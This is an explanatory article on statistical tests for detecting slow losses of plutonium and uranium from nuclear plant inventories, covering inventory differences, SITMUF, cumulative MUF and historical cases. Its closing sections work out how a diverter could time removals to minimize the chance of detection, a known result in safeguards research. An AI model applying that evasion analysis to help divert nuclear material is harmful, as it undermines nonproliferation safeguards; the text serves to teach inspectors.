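# Sequential tests for detecting slow losses from nuclear material and AI chip inventories

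## What an inventory difference is, and why slow losses hide in it

Nuclear material accountancy means keeping measured accounts of the uranium and plutonium at a site so that the operator and outside inspectors can tell whether any is missing. The operator records every delivery and dispatch, takes stock at regular intervals, and compares the stock on hand with the stock the records imply. The gap between the two is called the inventory difference, or material unaccounted for (MUF). At plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, solution or gas, the gap is almost never zero because the measurements are imperfect. Sequential tests are statistical procedures that combine a series of inventory differences to detect losses too small to stand out in any one of them.

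### The balance equation

Each account covers one part of a plant, the material balance area, and the time between two successive stocktakings, the balance period. At the end of the period the operator computes:

inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms on the right make up the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The last term is the amount the operator measures, which becomes the opening inventory of the next period. A positive difference is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a training manual from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, uses this sign convention. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, subtracts the book inventory from the measured one, so a loss at a European plant appears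 as a negative number.

A hypothetical plant closes its books every month. It starts one month with 125.0 kg of plutonium, receives 45.0 kg and ships 41.0 kg, which gives a book inventory of 129.0 kg. At the end of the month its staff measure 128.2 kg, so the inventory difference is 0.8 kg. Whether that difference is evidence that plutonium has left the building depends on how accurate the measurements are.

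### Random error, systematic error and σ

Abbas and Peerani (2023), in the European course textbook *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation*, compare nuclear accounts with bank accounts to show where they differ. A bank statement is exact because money comes in whole units. Inspectors can count sealed items such as fuel assemblies in the same way, but someone has to weigh powder and solution, sample them and analyse the sample, and two careful measurements of the same batch will differ slightly.

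That disagreement has two parts. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the handbook to an accountancy software package from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, writes a measurement as:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error, which takes a new value at every measurement, and s is the systematic error, a bias that stays the same until technicians recalibrate the instrument. Both average zero in the long run, and each has its own standard deviation. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

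Systematic measurement error matters a good deal when looking for slow losses because it can produce the same inventory differences. Suppose the scale at the invented plant's receiving dock reads 1% high. Until the next calibration, it adds about 0.45 kg a month to the recorded receipts, which raises the inventory difference by as much as a thief removing 0.45 kg a month would.

The standard deviation that an inventory difference would have from measurement error alone is called sigma (σ). Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a page of documentation for the same software, derives it by adding up the variances (squared standard deviations) of the terms in the balance equation. With one measurement point for each term, the result is:

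σ² ≈ (R² + S² + O² + C²)(δr² + δs²) − 2·O·C·δs²

R, S, O and C stand for receipts, shipments, opening inventory and closing inventory, and δr and δs are the relative standard deviations of the random and systematic errors. The subtracted term arises because the same instruments measure the opening and closing inventories. If they read high both times, most of the bias cancels in the subtraction. With both kinds of error at 1%, the hypothetical plant has a σ of 2.0 kg, compared with about 2.7 kg without the cancellation. The observed difference of 0.8 kg is therefore less than half of σ, well within what measurement error alone could produce in a month.

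### Testing a single difference

The usual test raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set threshold. A one-sided test considers only apparent losses. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm probability of 5%, so a plant that has lost nothing will exceed it in about one period out of twenty. For the invented plant, that threshold is about 3.3 kg. Pillay describes a two-sided test, which treats a loss or gain as an anomaly if it falls outside a band around zero that holds 95% of the differences expected from measurement error alone.

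The detection probability, or power, is the chance that the test raises an alarm when a stated loss has occurred. It depends on the size of the loss relative to σ. At the 5% threshold, a loss of one σ triggers an alarm 26% of the time, a loss of two σ 64% of the time, and a loss of 3.29σ 95% of the time. Lowering the threshold would raise these percentages but also the false alarm probability. For a single difference, only better measurement can improve both at once.

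Suppose the loss is half a σ, which at the invented plant is 1 kg a month. The test flags it in about 13% of periods. Since a plant with no loss sets off the alarm in 5% of periods, an inspector who saw the occasional alarm would have little reason to suspect theft. Thresholds in use can be higher. Euratom asks an operator for an explanation when the difference exceeds 2σ and for a formal investigation when it exceeds 3σ, according to Abbas and Peerani. With a loss of half a σ, the difference would exceed 2σ in about 7% of periods and 3σ in fewer than 1%.

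Waiting for more months does not help much if the inspector judges each month separately. After eight months the thief has 8 kg. At the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one alarm over those months is about 66%, but at an honest plant it is 34%. To keep the false alarm probability at 5% over all eight months, the inspector has to raise the monthly threshold to about 2.5σ, and the chance of detecting the theft then falls to about 17%. These figures treat the months as independent, which is not quite right, because each closing inventory enters two successive differences. The eight differences scatter around 1 kg instead of around zero, but a month-by-month test does not use that evidence.

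### Abrupt and protracted losses

An abrupt loss falls within one balance period, while a protracted loss, or slow loss, is spread over many. The same total is easier to detect when it is taken abruptly. If the thief at the hypothetical plant took all 8 kg in a single month, the loss would be 4σ, and the same 5% test would detect it 99% of the time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, makes a similar distinction in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). An abrupt diversion removes a militarily useful amount in a single action, while a protracted diversion reaches the same amount through a series of small removals over a material balance period. For the IAEA, that period usually runs for a year, from one full physical inventory to the next, so a diversion it calls protracted may fall within a single period in its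 books. At a plant that also closes its accounts every month, the same diversion would span twelve monthly periods.

The glossary calls the thief's method "diversion into MUF". The diverter removes material, lets the shortfall appear in the inventory difference, and relies on σ being large enough to mask it. Unlike methods such as overstating a shipment or substituting dummy items for real ones, it requires no forged records. The IAEA accepts that the chance of detection is low where measurements are poor or where a plant's inventory or throughput is very large.

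### The goals for plutonium and the size of a reprocessing plant

The smallest loss that matters depends on what someone could make with the missing material. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. It includes material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining, so it is not the same as a critical mass.

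The IAEA also estimates that a prepared state would need one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide or nitrate into finished metal components, and seven to ten days if it started from metal. Its inspection goal therefore has a quantity component, which covers the loss of a significant quantity over a material balance period, and a timeliness component, which covers an abrupt diversion of the same amount during the year. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), the timeliness goal for unirradiated plutonium is one month, though the IAEA may allow longer in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

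Measurement errors tend to grow in proportion to the amount of material, but the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. A loss of that size is therefore hard to detect at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the industry, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. There, 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium processed in a year, while the measurement uncertainty is about 1%. Miller estimated that with one physical inventory a year, the smallest loss that accountancy could reliably detect was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Reliable detection here meant a 95% detection probability at a 5% false alarm probability. That requires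 a loss of 3.29σ, so his figure implies a σ of about 75 kg.

The calculation is old, but its main input, the expected uncertainty, has not changed much. Abbas and Peerani's table still gives 1% for plutonium reprocessing, compared with 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 0.2% for uranium enrichment.

Closing the books monthly instead of yearly would reduce Rokkasho's σ from 75 kg to roughly 6 kg, close to the significant quantity of 8 kg, if the measurement error stayed at 1% of throughput. This estimate is rough and somewhat optimistic because it omits the error in measuring the plutonium held inside the plant, which does not shrink with a shorter period. At a σ of 6 kg, an abrupt loss of 8 kg would trigger an alarm about four times in ten, whereas at a σ of 75 kg it would barely raise the alarm rate above the false alarm rate.

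Material left in equipment is another innocent source of inventory differences. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, which started up in 1988, the difference had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Lyman attributes the growth to powder that stuck to equipment and collected in cracks, where stocktaking missed it. Instruments could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The operator spent $100 million to clean out and replace the equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the difference was below 10 kg.

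### How sequential testing arose

Closing balances much more often than once a year became known as near-real-time accountancy. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, a report from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany, give two reasons for it: a yearly balance may reveal a loss too late, and in a large plant its errors may be so great that the detection probability is unacceptably low. More frequent balances could solve both problems, but they also gave inspectors a series of differences to interpret. An international workshop at Karlsruhe studied how to interpret them from December 1980 to July 1982. Its members proposed several sequential tests, some already familiar from industrial quality control, and the 1985 report compared the most promising on a model reprocessing plant with a throughput of 1,000 tonnes a year.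 The comparison assumed that the operator's data were honest and left inspectors to check them.

The Karlsruhe group found a conflict between maximizing the chance of detecting a loss and detecting it early, which has shaped the field since. If a thief spreads the removals as cleverly as possible, a single test of the overall balance at the end is most likely to detect them, but early warning requires a test at every intermediate closing of the balance. Avenhaus and colleagues found no procedure that was best in all circumstances and left the choice to governments and safeguards authorities.

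By the end of the decade, Los Alamos was teaching near-real-time accountancy to American officials and plant staff. Pillay's manual for this training states that a test on the current balance is suited to detecting a single large loss, while detecting a series of small losses requires sequential procedures. By then the laboratory had also written DECANAL, a computer program that analysed sequences of balances for signs of loss and estimated the amount lost.

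In Britain the method was used at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, where officials from Euratom and the plant's operator, BNFL, described it in 2001 as fully operational. The plant later suffered a protracted loss when a broken feed pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. By Lyman's account, nobody noticed for about eight months. The first sign came in March 2005, when the safeguards department's accounts showed an anomalous gap between the plutonium that should have arrived in the fuel and the amount the plant had measured. BNFL then said in its review that the accountancy system was meant to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time, and Lyman concluded that the 2001 claim had been a bluff.

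## Turning correlated differences into independent ones

Closing the books more often gives an inspector more differences to combine, but those differences are correlated. An error in one stocktaking affects the balances for the periods before and after it, and a scale that reads high affects every balance until someone recalibrates it. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that this correlation causes no mathematical difficulty for a single test after a fixed number of periods, but it does for tests that reach a decision at every closing. Many of those tests assume that each observation is independent of the ones before. Statisticians therefore convert the differences into an independent series and test that instead.

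### Why the differences are correlated

Suppose nothing is missing from the invented plant, and its difference of 0.8 kg arose because staff measured the closing stock as 128.2 kg when 129.0 kg was there. The next month then opens with 128.2 kg in the books. If staff measure everything correctly from then on, they will find 0.8 kg more than the books imply, and the second difference will be −0.8 kg. The random error in a stocktaking therefore enters two successive differences with opposite signs.

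Let Iᵢ be the measured inventory at the end of period i, and Tᵢ the measured receipts minus shipments during it. The inventory difference is:

dᵢ = Iᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ − Iᵢ

If all the errors are random and independent, the variance of dᵢ is the sum of the variances of its three terms. The covariance between dᵢ and dᵢ₊₁ is minus the variance of Iᵢ, the one measurement they share, and differences further apart are uncorrelated. When every stocktaking is equally accurate, the correlation between consecutive differences lies between 0 and −0.5, approaching −0.5 as the transfer errors shrink.

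Systematic errors mostly work in the opposite direction. A receiving scale that reads high raises the difference in every period, which makes the differences positively correlated however far apart they are. Sandia National Laboratories, in the documentation of its accountancy software, derives the covariance from the amounts measured and the relative errors. With one measurement point for each term, and the same relative errors throughout, the formula reduces to:

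covariance of dᵢ and dⱼ ≈ δs² [RᵢRⱼ + SᵢSⱼ + (Iᵢ − Iᵢ₋₁)(Iⱼ − Iⱼ₋₁)]

As before, R and S are receipts and shipments, and δr and δs are the random and systematic relative standard deviations. Neighbouring periods have an additional term, −δr²Iᵢ², from the stocktaking they share.

At the invented plant, both kinds of error are 1%. If it receives 45 kg and ships 41 kg every month without recalibrating, the systematic errors add about 0.37 kg² to the covariance between any two months. Nearly all of that comes from the transfers, because a constant bias in the stocktakings cancels when the stock barely changes. For neighbouring months, the shared stocktaking subtracts about 1.64 kg², leaving −1.27 kg². Since the variance of each difference is about 3.95 kg², the correlation is roughly −0.3 between neighbouring months and +0.1 between other months. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a square table with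 these variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

### Stewart's opening inventory

Kirkland Stewart, who worked for General Electric at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, came to the problem by another route. He wanted a better estimate of the stock. At Hanford, the measured inventory at the end of one month became the opening inventory of the next, and the book inventory played no further part. His paper *Some Statistical Aspects of B-PID's and Ending Inventories*, printed in the US Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC and Contractor SS Materials Management Meeting*, a 1959 volume of conference papers, compares this to analysing two samples as a check on the measurement and then using only one of them to estimate the average. (B-PID was Hanford's name for the inventory difference, with the opposite sign from the one used here.)

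If nothing has gone missing, the book inventory and the measured inventory are both unbiased estimates of the same stock. A weighted average of the two is also unbiased, and its variance is smallest when each weight is inversely proportional to that estimate's variance. In Stewart's example, the measured inventory is 50 units at the start of a month and 78 at the end, and net receipts are 25. Each inventory measurement has a variance of 2 and the net receipts have a variance of 1, so the book inventory is 75 (50 + 25) with a variance of 3 (2 + 1). The best weights are 0.4 for the book inventory and 0.6 for the closing measurement. They give an estimate of 76.8 with a variance of 1.2, which is 40% below that of the closing measurement alone.

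Several months of accounts provide more estimates to combine. Stewart made up four months of accounts for a stock with a true final value of 20 units and added a random error with a standard deviation of one to every figure. The final stock could then be estimated in five ways, from the last measurement or from any of the four earlier ones plus the net receipts since. The best combination gives the last measurement a weight of 34/55 and the earlier ones 13/55, 5/55, 2/55 and 1/55. The result was 21.30, hardly closer to the true value than the 21.38 of the last measurement alone. This was only one run, however, and over many runs the combined estimate would have a 38% lower variance than the last measurement.

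To use this estimate for detecting losses, Stewart put it in place of the measured opening inventory. If Îᵢ is the best estimate of the stock at the end of period i, the new difference is:

zᵢ = Îᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ − Iᵢ

The first new difference is the same as the ordinary one. The others follow from a simple recursion, in which w is the weight on the book inventory:

zᵢ₊₁ = dᵢ₊₁ + wᵢzᵢ, with wᵢ = variance of Iᵢ / variance of zᵢ

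This choice of weight also removes the correlation. The covariance between z₁ and z₂ is w₁ times the variance of d₁, minus the variance of I₁, and it is zero exactly when w₁ minimizes the variance of the stock estimate. Avenhaus and colleagues prove that the same holds for every later period.

Stewart also offered a shortcut for a plant whose measurements are equally accurate every month. The weights soon settle down, so staff can use their final values from the start. If c is the variance of the net receipts divided by the variance of a stocktaking, the long-run weight on the measured inventory is:

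t = [√((c + 2)² − 4) − c] / 2

On the four months of made-up accounts, the shortcut gave 21.296 and the exact weights gave 21.302. With fixed weights, the new differences are slightly correlated at first, but the correlation between successive ones tends to zero and is very small by the fourth month for most values of c.

His most useful result for safeguards concerns a constant loss of Δ per month. Ordinary differences scatter around Δ however long the loss continues. The average of the new ones grows:

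expected zₙ = (Δ/t)[1 − (1 − t)ⁿ]

With t at one half, the expected value rises from Δ towards 2Δ, because the estimated opening stock is based partly on the books, which still include the missing material. Part of each month's loss therefore reappears in the next month's difference, a smaller part in the one after that, and so on.

These results require random errors that are independent from one measurement to the next. Stewart also considered the effect of bias. A constant bias in the stocktakings cancels out, but one in receipts minus shipments is algebraically the same as a loss of that amount every month, so it grows in the new differences just as a loss would. He regarded this as an advantage because plant staff ought to find and correct such biases, but it causes false alarms for an inspector looking for theft.

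The 1959 paper states most of its results without the algebra. It reports excellent agreement between theory and trials on simulated and historical data, but gives no figures for those trials. A Hanford report, *B-PID and Inventory Estimates with Minimum Variance*, also works through simulated and actual cases that agree with the theory. Stewart's later paper, *Minimum Variance Linear Unbiased Estimators of Loss and Inventory*, estimates the size of a constant loss as well as the stock, and includes a method simple enough for a desk calculator.

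Morrison and Pike (1977) reached the same transformation from control engineering. *Optimal State Estimation Theory Applied to Safeguards Accounting* proposed estimating losses with the Kalman filter, which predicts the state of a system, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and corrects the prediction according to the uncertainty of each. Avenhaus and colleagues concluded that Morrison and Pike's approach was exactly the same as Stewart's, though in completely different terminology.

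### ITMUF and SITMUF

Stewart's method breaks down when errors carry over from one period to another. If technicians do not recalibrate the instruments after each period, according to Avenhaus and colleagues, the opening inventory with the smallest variance no longer produces uncorrelated differences. The remedy is to give up the search for the best opening inventory and solve for uncorrelated differences directly. Each new difference is the ordinary one plus a multiple of every earlier one:

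r₁ = d₁
r₂ = d₂ + a₂₁d₁
r₃ = d₃ + a₃₁d₁ + a₃₂d₂

For n periods there are n(n − 1)/2 unknown multipliers. Each pair of new differences must have zero covariance, which gives n(n − 1)/2 equations, so the equations determine the multipliers.

Pike, Woods and Rose, in a 1980 report from the University of Reading in England, interpreted the solution in terms of conditional expectations. (This Pike is not the one who worked with Morrison.) From each difference, one subtracts the value that the earlier differences would lead one to expect if nothing had been lost. Sandia credits Pike and Woods with the name for the result, independent transformed MUF, or ITMUF:

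ITMUFᵢ = dᵢ − E(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁) = dᵢ − sᵀΣᵢ₋₁⁻¹d₍ᵢ₋₁₎

Here Σᵢ₋₁ is the covariance matrix of the earlier differences, d₍ᵢ₋₁₎ is the column of their observed values, and s is the column of their covariances with dᵢ. This is the residual from a regression of the current difference on all the earlier ones. Its variance is:

vᵢ = σᵢ² − sᵀΣᵢ₋₁⁻¹s

The variance can never exceed that of the original difference, because the subtraction removes the part of the measurement error that earlier balances have already revealed. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardized version, SITMUF:

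SITMUFᵢ = ITMUFᵢ / √vᵢ

When nothing has been lost, the SITMUF values each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and no two are correlated. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the values are also independent. When the errors of different periods are unrelated, ITMUF is identical to Stewart's new difference, and SITMUF is that difference divided by its standard deviation.

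Independence makes false alarms much easier to control, because the chance that several independent values all stay below their thresholds is the product of the separate chances. The earlier threshold of about 2.5σ for eight months relied on this rule, which is only approximate for the ordinary differences but exact for SITMUF. The SITMUF threshold depends on the number of periods and not on the plant, so an inspector can find it without simulating each plant's accounts.

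### Computing the series with a Cholesky factor

Inverting a new matrix at every closing is laborious. Rick Picard, a statistician at Los Alamos, showed that a standard piece of matrix algebra produces the whole SITMUF series at once. Any valid covariance matrix without redundant entries can be written as:

Σ = CCᵀ

C is the Cholesky factor, a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere above it. (It has nothing to do with the closing inventory, for which C stood earlier.) If d is the column of inventory differences, the column of SITMUF values is:

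y = C⁻¹d

The covariance matrix of y is C⁻¹Σ(C⁻¹)ᵀ. Substituting CCᵀ for Σ gives the identity matrix, so the values in y are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. C has zeros above its diagonal, so each SITMUF value depends only on the current and earlier differences, and the inspector can calculate it as soon as the books close. The diagonal entries of C are the standard deviations √vᵢ.

The values can be computed one at a time, without computing C⁻¹. The first is d₁ divided by the first diagonal entry of C. Each later value comes from subtracting the contributions of the values already found from the corresponding difference, then dividing by the next diagonal entry.

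### A three-period example

Suppose that each stocktaking has a variance of 1 kg² and each period's net receipts a variance of 0.5 kg², all from random error. This is the same ratio as in Stewart's example. Every difference then has a variance of 2.5 kg², neighbours have a covariance of −1 kg², and the first and third differences are uncorrelated. The Cholesky calculation gives:

y₁ = d₁ / 1.581
y₂ = (d₂ + 0.632y₁) / 1.449
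y₃ = (d₃ + 0.690y₂) / 1.423

In terms of the original differences, the numerators are d₁, d₂ + 0.4d₁ and d₃ + 0.476d₂ + 0.190d₁. The multiplier 0.4 is the weight Stewart's method gives to the book inventory at the end of the first period. The divisors fall because the estimate of opening stock improves with each new balance.

The table shows the expected values for two thefts of 3 kg in all. The columns headed d/σ give the ordinary differences divided by their standard deviation of 1.581 kg.

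| Period | 1 kg taken each period: d/σ | 1 kg taken each period: SITMUF | 3 kg taken in period 1: d/σ | 3 kg taken in period 1: SITMUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.40 |

With the slow loss, the ordinary value stays at 0.63 while SITMUF nearly doubles. If the thief continued, SITMUF would level off at about 1.41. The smaller divisors cause part of the increase, but most of it comes from earlier losses that remain in the estimated opening stock.

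Over three periods, if the inspector tests each value separately and holds the overall false alarm probability at 5%, the chance of detecting the loss with at least one alarm is about 20% with the ordinary differences and 32% with SITMUF. Avenhaus and colleagues could not prove that the transformed differences always do better in this kind of test, but they found numerically that they do over a wide range of conditions.

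The transformation puts the evidence into a form that simple tests can use, but it adds no information. Multiplying y by C recovers the original differences, so a test that used all of them together and allowed for Σ could do just as well.

Transforming the differences doesn't make an abrupt loss in the first period easier to detect that month, because there is no earlier balance to improve the estimate. The loss then makes the estimated opening stock for the second period too high by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 kg, which looks like another loss even though the thief took nothing that month. By the third period the excess has shrunk to 0.57 kg. A test that accumulates evidence can use these later values, but an inspector should not read them as further thefts. If the thief waited and took the 3 kg in the third period, the expected SITMUF value that month would be 2.11, compared with 1.90 for the ordinary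 difference.

### When the errors persist

The steady rise in the example depends on the errors being random. Picard's chapter in Pillay's manual describes a contrasting case, the blending and packaging step of a hypothetical uranium conversion plant that closes its books every day. The area holds almost no material at closing time, so the daily differences share almost no stocktaking error, but systematic errors remain. Each daily difference has a variance of 6.50 kg², and every pair of days has a covariance of +2.02 kg².

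Picard supposes that no uranium disappears for ten days, 2.55 kg disappears on each of the next twenty, and the loss then stops. His variances give an expected SITMUF value of 1.16 on the first day of the loss. This is higher than the 1.00 expected for the ordinary standardized difference, because ten balances averaging zero are evidence that the instruments are not biased. By the last day of the loss, the expected value has fallen to 0.46, because a biased instrument would also produce a long run of positive differences. The day after the loss stops, it drops to −0.74, because the calculation now predicts a positive difference while the actual one averages zero.

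A thief who started on the first day would be even harder to detect, because the expected value would fall from 1.00 on day 1 to 0.23 on day 10 and 0.08 on day 30. Picard states as a general rule that a recurring loss is harder to detect if it starts immediately after a cleanout, when staff empty the equipment and the series of balances begins again. No transformation of the same data can separate such a loss from a systematic error that lasts through the whole series.

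Most plants have both kinds of correlation. At the invented plant, with the covariances calculated earlier and no recalibration, a constant loss of 1 kg a month gives expected SITMUF values of about 0.50, 0.70, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.51 over five months. The value rises while the shared stocktaking errors dominate, then falls as the loss becomes harder to distinguish from a bias. Regular recalibration would reduce the fall by preventing one bias from affecting the whole series.

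Since a real loss can make some of the transformed differences negative, Avenhaus and colleagues suggest a two-sided test on them. But splitting the false alarm probability between the two sides raises the threshold for an apparent loss.

### Where the covariance matrix comes from

The transformation assumes that the inspector knows the covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is wrong, the transformed values may still be correlated or have a standard deviation other than one, and the false alarm probability will differ from the intended one. Picard notes that even a sound estimate of Σ leaves the transformed values slightly dependent.

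Analysts usually build Σ by propagating each instrument's error through the balance equation, as in the covariance formula above. This requires the amounts measured in each period, the random and systematic errors of every measurement, and the dates of recalibration. Shoman notes that the calibration period varies between measurement systems, so a single period for the whole plant may not be enough. Sandia National Laboratories' software recalculates Σ at every closing, as new measurements arrive. Its documentation mentions the alternative of waiting until a year of balances has given a good approximation of Σ, then transforming them all together. Waiting would sacrifice the early warning that frequent closings are meant to provide.

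The variance can also be estimated from the plant's own record of differences, but the result can mislead. Stewart considered a common quality-control technique that estimates the variance as half the average squared change from one value to the next. The technique is attractive because a steady loss cancels out of the changes. But neighbouring values of ordinary inventory differences are negatively correlated, which makes the changes too large. In the three-period example, the method would give a variance of 3.5 kg² instead of 2.5 kg², an overestimate of 40%. Stewart showed how to correct for this when the ratio of transfer error to stocktaking error is known, but that ratio has to come from knowledge of the instruments.

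## Adding up the differences

An inspector who tests the SITMUF values one at a time can still miss a slow loss that raises each one only a little. The simplest way to combine the evidence is to add up the original differences.

### The running total

Safeguards statisticians call the running total CUMUF, for cumulative MUF. After n periods it is:

CUMUFₙ = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = I₀ + (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) − Iₙ

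As before, I is a measured inventory and T is a period's measured receipts minus shipments. The intermediate inventories cancel, so the total equals the inventory difference the operator would have found by closing the books only once, at the end of the n periods.

On average, the total equals the amount taken so far (zero if there has been no loss), regardless of how the thief timed the removals. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that, after an alarm, the total therefore also gives the inspector an unbiased estimate of how much is missing.

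### Why waiting longer stops helping

Suppose a thief takes an amount Δ in every period. After n periods the total averages nΔ. If the stock stays roughly level and nobody recalibrates the instruments, the variance of the total is:

variance of CUMUFₙ ≈ 2ω² + nτ² + n²β²

Here ω² is the random-error variance of one stocktaking, τ² is the random-error variance of one period's net receipts, and β² is the variance of the bias in one period's net receipts. The ratio of the loss to the standard deviation of the total determines the detection probability:

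nΔ / √(2ω² + nτ² + n²β²)

The loss grows in proportion to n, while the random error in the transfers grows only with √n because high and low readings partly offset each other. Without bias, the ratio of loss to error would rise without limit, and the inspector would eventually catch any steady loss. But a bias adds the same amount in every period, so its contribution also grows in proportion to n. Once the bias dominates the error, the ratio levels off at Δ/β, and waiting longer barely raises it.

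At the invented plant, 2ω² is about 3.2 kg², and τ² and β² are both about 0.37 kg². From the fourth month, the bias term is larger than the other two combined. The table shows the chance of detecting a loss of 1 kg a month with a single test of the total at a 5% false alarm probability. It ignores the slow growth of the plant's stock, which makes little difference. The last column assumes that technicians recalibrate the instruments for receipts and shipments every month, so each month's bias is independent of the others.

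| Months | Loss so far | σ of the total, no recalibration | Detection probability, no recalibration | Detection probability, monthly recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg | 2.0 kg | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 kg | 2.8 kg | 29% | 36% |
| 6 | 6 kg | 4.3 kg | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | 12 kg | 7.8 kg | 46% | 96% |
| 24 | 24 kg | 15.0 kg | 48% | over 99% |

Adding up the differences helps in the early months. After eight months, the total has a 43% chance of revealing the theft, compared with about 17% for eight separate monthly tests. Without recalibration, though, the detection probability never exceeds 50%, even after the thief has taken several significant quantities. A steady loss would have to exceed 3.29β, or about 2 kg a month, to be detected with 95% probability in the long run.

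An inspector who underestimates the systematic error will also get false alarms. Beedgen (1987) showed this in *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*. PROSA is a computer program from Karlsruhe that tests series of balances. Beedgen simulated a reprocessing plant with no losses, where the input measurements had random and systematic errors of 1%, but entered 0.3% for both in the program. The running total went far beyond its thresholds. When he entered the correct values, the same data raised no alarm.

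### The best test for a known loss pattern

The plain total gives every difference the same weight. An inspector who knew when the thief had taken the material could choose better weights. Let m be the loss pattern, a column listing the amount taken in each period, and d the column of observed differences. The inspector must decide whether the differences scatter around zero or around m. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test is most powerful for choosing between two fully specified possibilities. The test divides the probability of the data under the loss pattern by their probability under no loss and raises an alarm when the ratio is high enough.

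If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the logarithm of that ratio is:

mᵀΣ⁻¹d − ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m

Only the first term depends on the data, so the Neyman-Pearson test raises an alarm when mᵀΣ⁻¹d exceeds a threshold. This statistic is a weighted sum of the differences, with weights that allow for both the loss pattern and the correlations. Its standard deviation is √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m), and its average rises from zero to mᵀΣ⁻¹m when the loss occurs. The loss therefore shifts it by this many standard deviations:

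D = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

At a 5% false alarm probability, the detection probability is Φ(D − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. D is also the square root of the sum of the squared expected SITMUF values, so it is easy to compute from the series in the previous section.

In the three-period example, a loss of 1 kg per period gives expected SITMUF values of 0.63, 0.97 and 1.17, so D = 1.645 and the detection probability is 50%. The best weights on the three differences are in the ratio 0.82 : 1.06 : 0.82, but equal weights do almost as well. The unweighted total has a variance of 3.5 kg², so a loss of 3 kg shifts it by 1.60 standard deviations and the detection probability is 48%. The three separate tests on SITMUF values had only a 32% chance of detecting the same loss.

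Knowing the timing of a loss helps more when the loss is abrupt. If the thief took all 3 kg in one period, the Neyman-Pearson test for that pattern would detect it 68% of the time for the first period and 74% for the second. The plain total would still detect it 48% of the time in both cases, because its chance of detection depends only on the amount taken.

In practice, the inspector doesn't know the loss pattern, so the Neyman-Pearson test serves mainly as a benchmark. No other test with the same false alarm probability is more likely to detect a given loss.

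### The pattern that is hardest to detect

A thief who wants to take a total of M can choose how to divide it among the periods. The safest division minimizes the chance of detection even when the inspector uses the Neyman-Pearson test. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) works out this division and how an inspector should respond.

The thief has to make mᵀΣ⁻¹m as small as possible while the entries of m add up to M. Let e be a column of ones, so that eᵀm = M and eᵀΣe is the variance of the total. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products of sums, gives:

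M² = (eᵀm)² ≤ (eᵀΣe)(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

Hence D can never be less than M/√(eᵀΣe). It reaches this minimum when the pattern is:

m* = M Σe / (eᵀΣe)

The entries of Σe are the row sums of the covariance matrix, so the thief should take material in proportion to them. Substituting m* into the Neyman-Pearson statistic gives a constant times eᵀd, so the best test against the pattern that is hardest to detect uses the sum of the differences.

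Neither side can improve on this. By testing the total, the inspector gets a detection probability of

Φ(M/√(eᵀΣe) − 1.645)

whatever pattern the thief chooses, because the total averages M in every case. By choosing m*, the thief can hold every possible test to that same figure. Avenhaus and colleagues call it the guaranteed probability of detection, and game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point. Frick had already found the guaranteed probability for tests that use a weighted sum of the differences in 1979, and the later result covers tests of every kind.

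In the three-period example the row sums are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A thief who wants 3 kg is therefore least likely to be detected if he takes 1.29 kg in the first period, 0.43 kg in the second and 1.29 kg in the third. He takes more in the first and last periods because only the errors from the opening and closing stocktakings remain in the total. The detection probability is then 48%, slightly below the 50% for equal amounts.

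The row sums also explain why m* is so hard to detect. If nothing is missing but the measurement errors happen to add up to M, the individual differences will, on average, follow the pattern m*. A thief who uses this pattern therefore imitates measurement error, so once the inspector knows the total, the separate differences contain no further evidence of theft.

A thief can come close to the best strategy without calculating a covariance matrix, by taking the same amount every month, because persistent bias makes the matrix's row sums nearly equal. At the invented plant, with no recalibration for a year, the hardest 12 kg theft to detect takes about 1.26 kg in each of the first and last months and 0.95 kg in each of the others, which is close to taking 1 kg every month.

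### One yearly balance or twelve monthly ones

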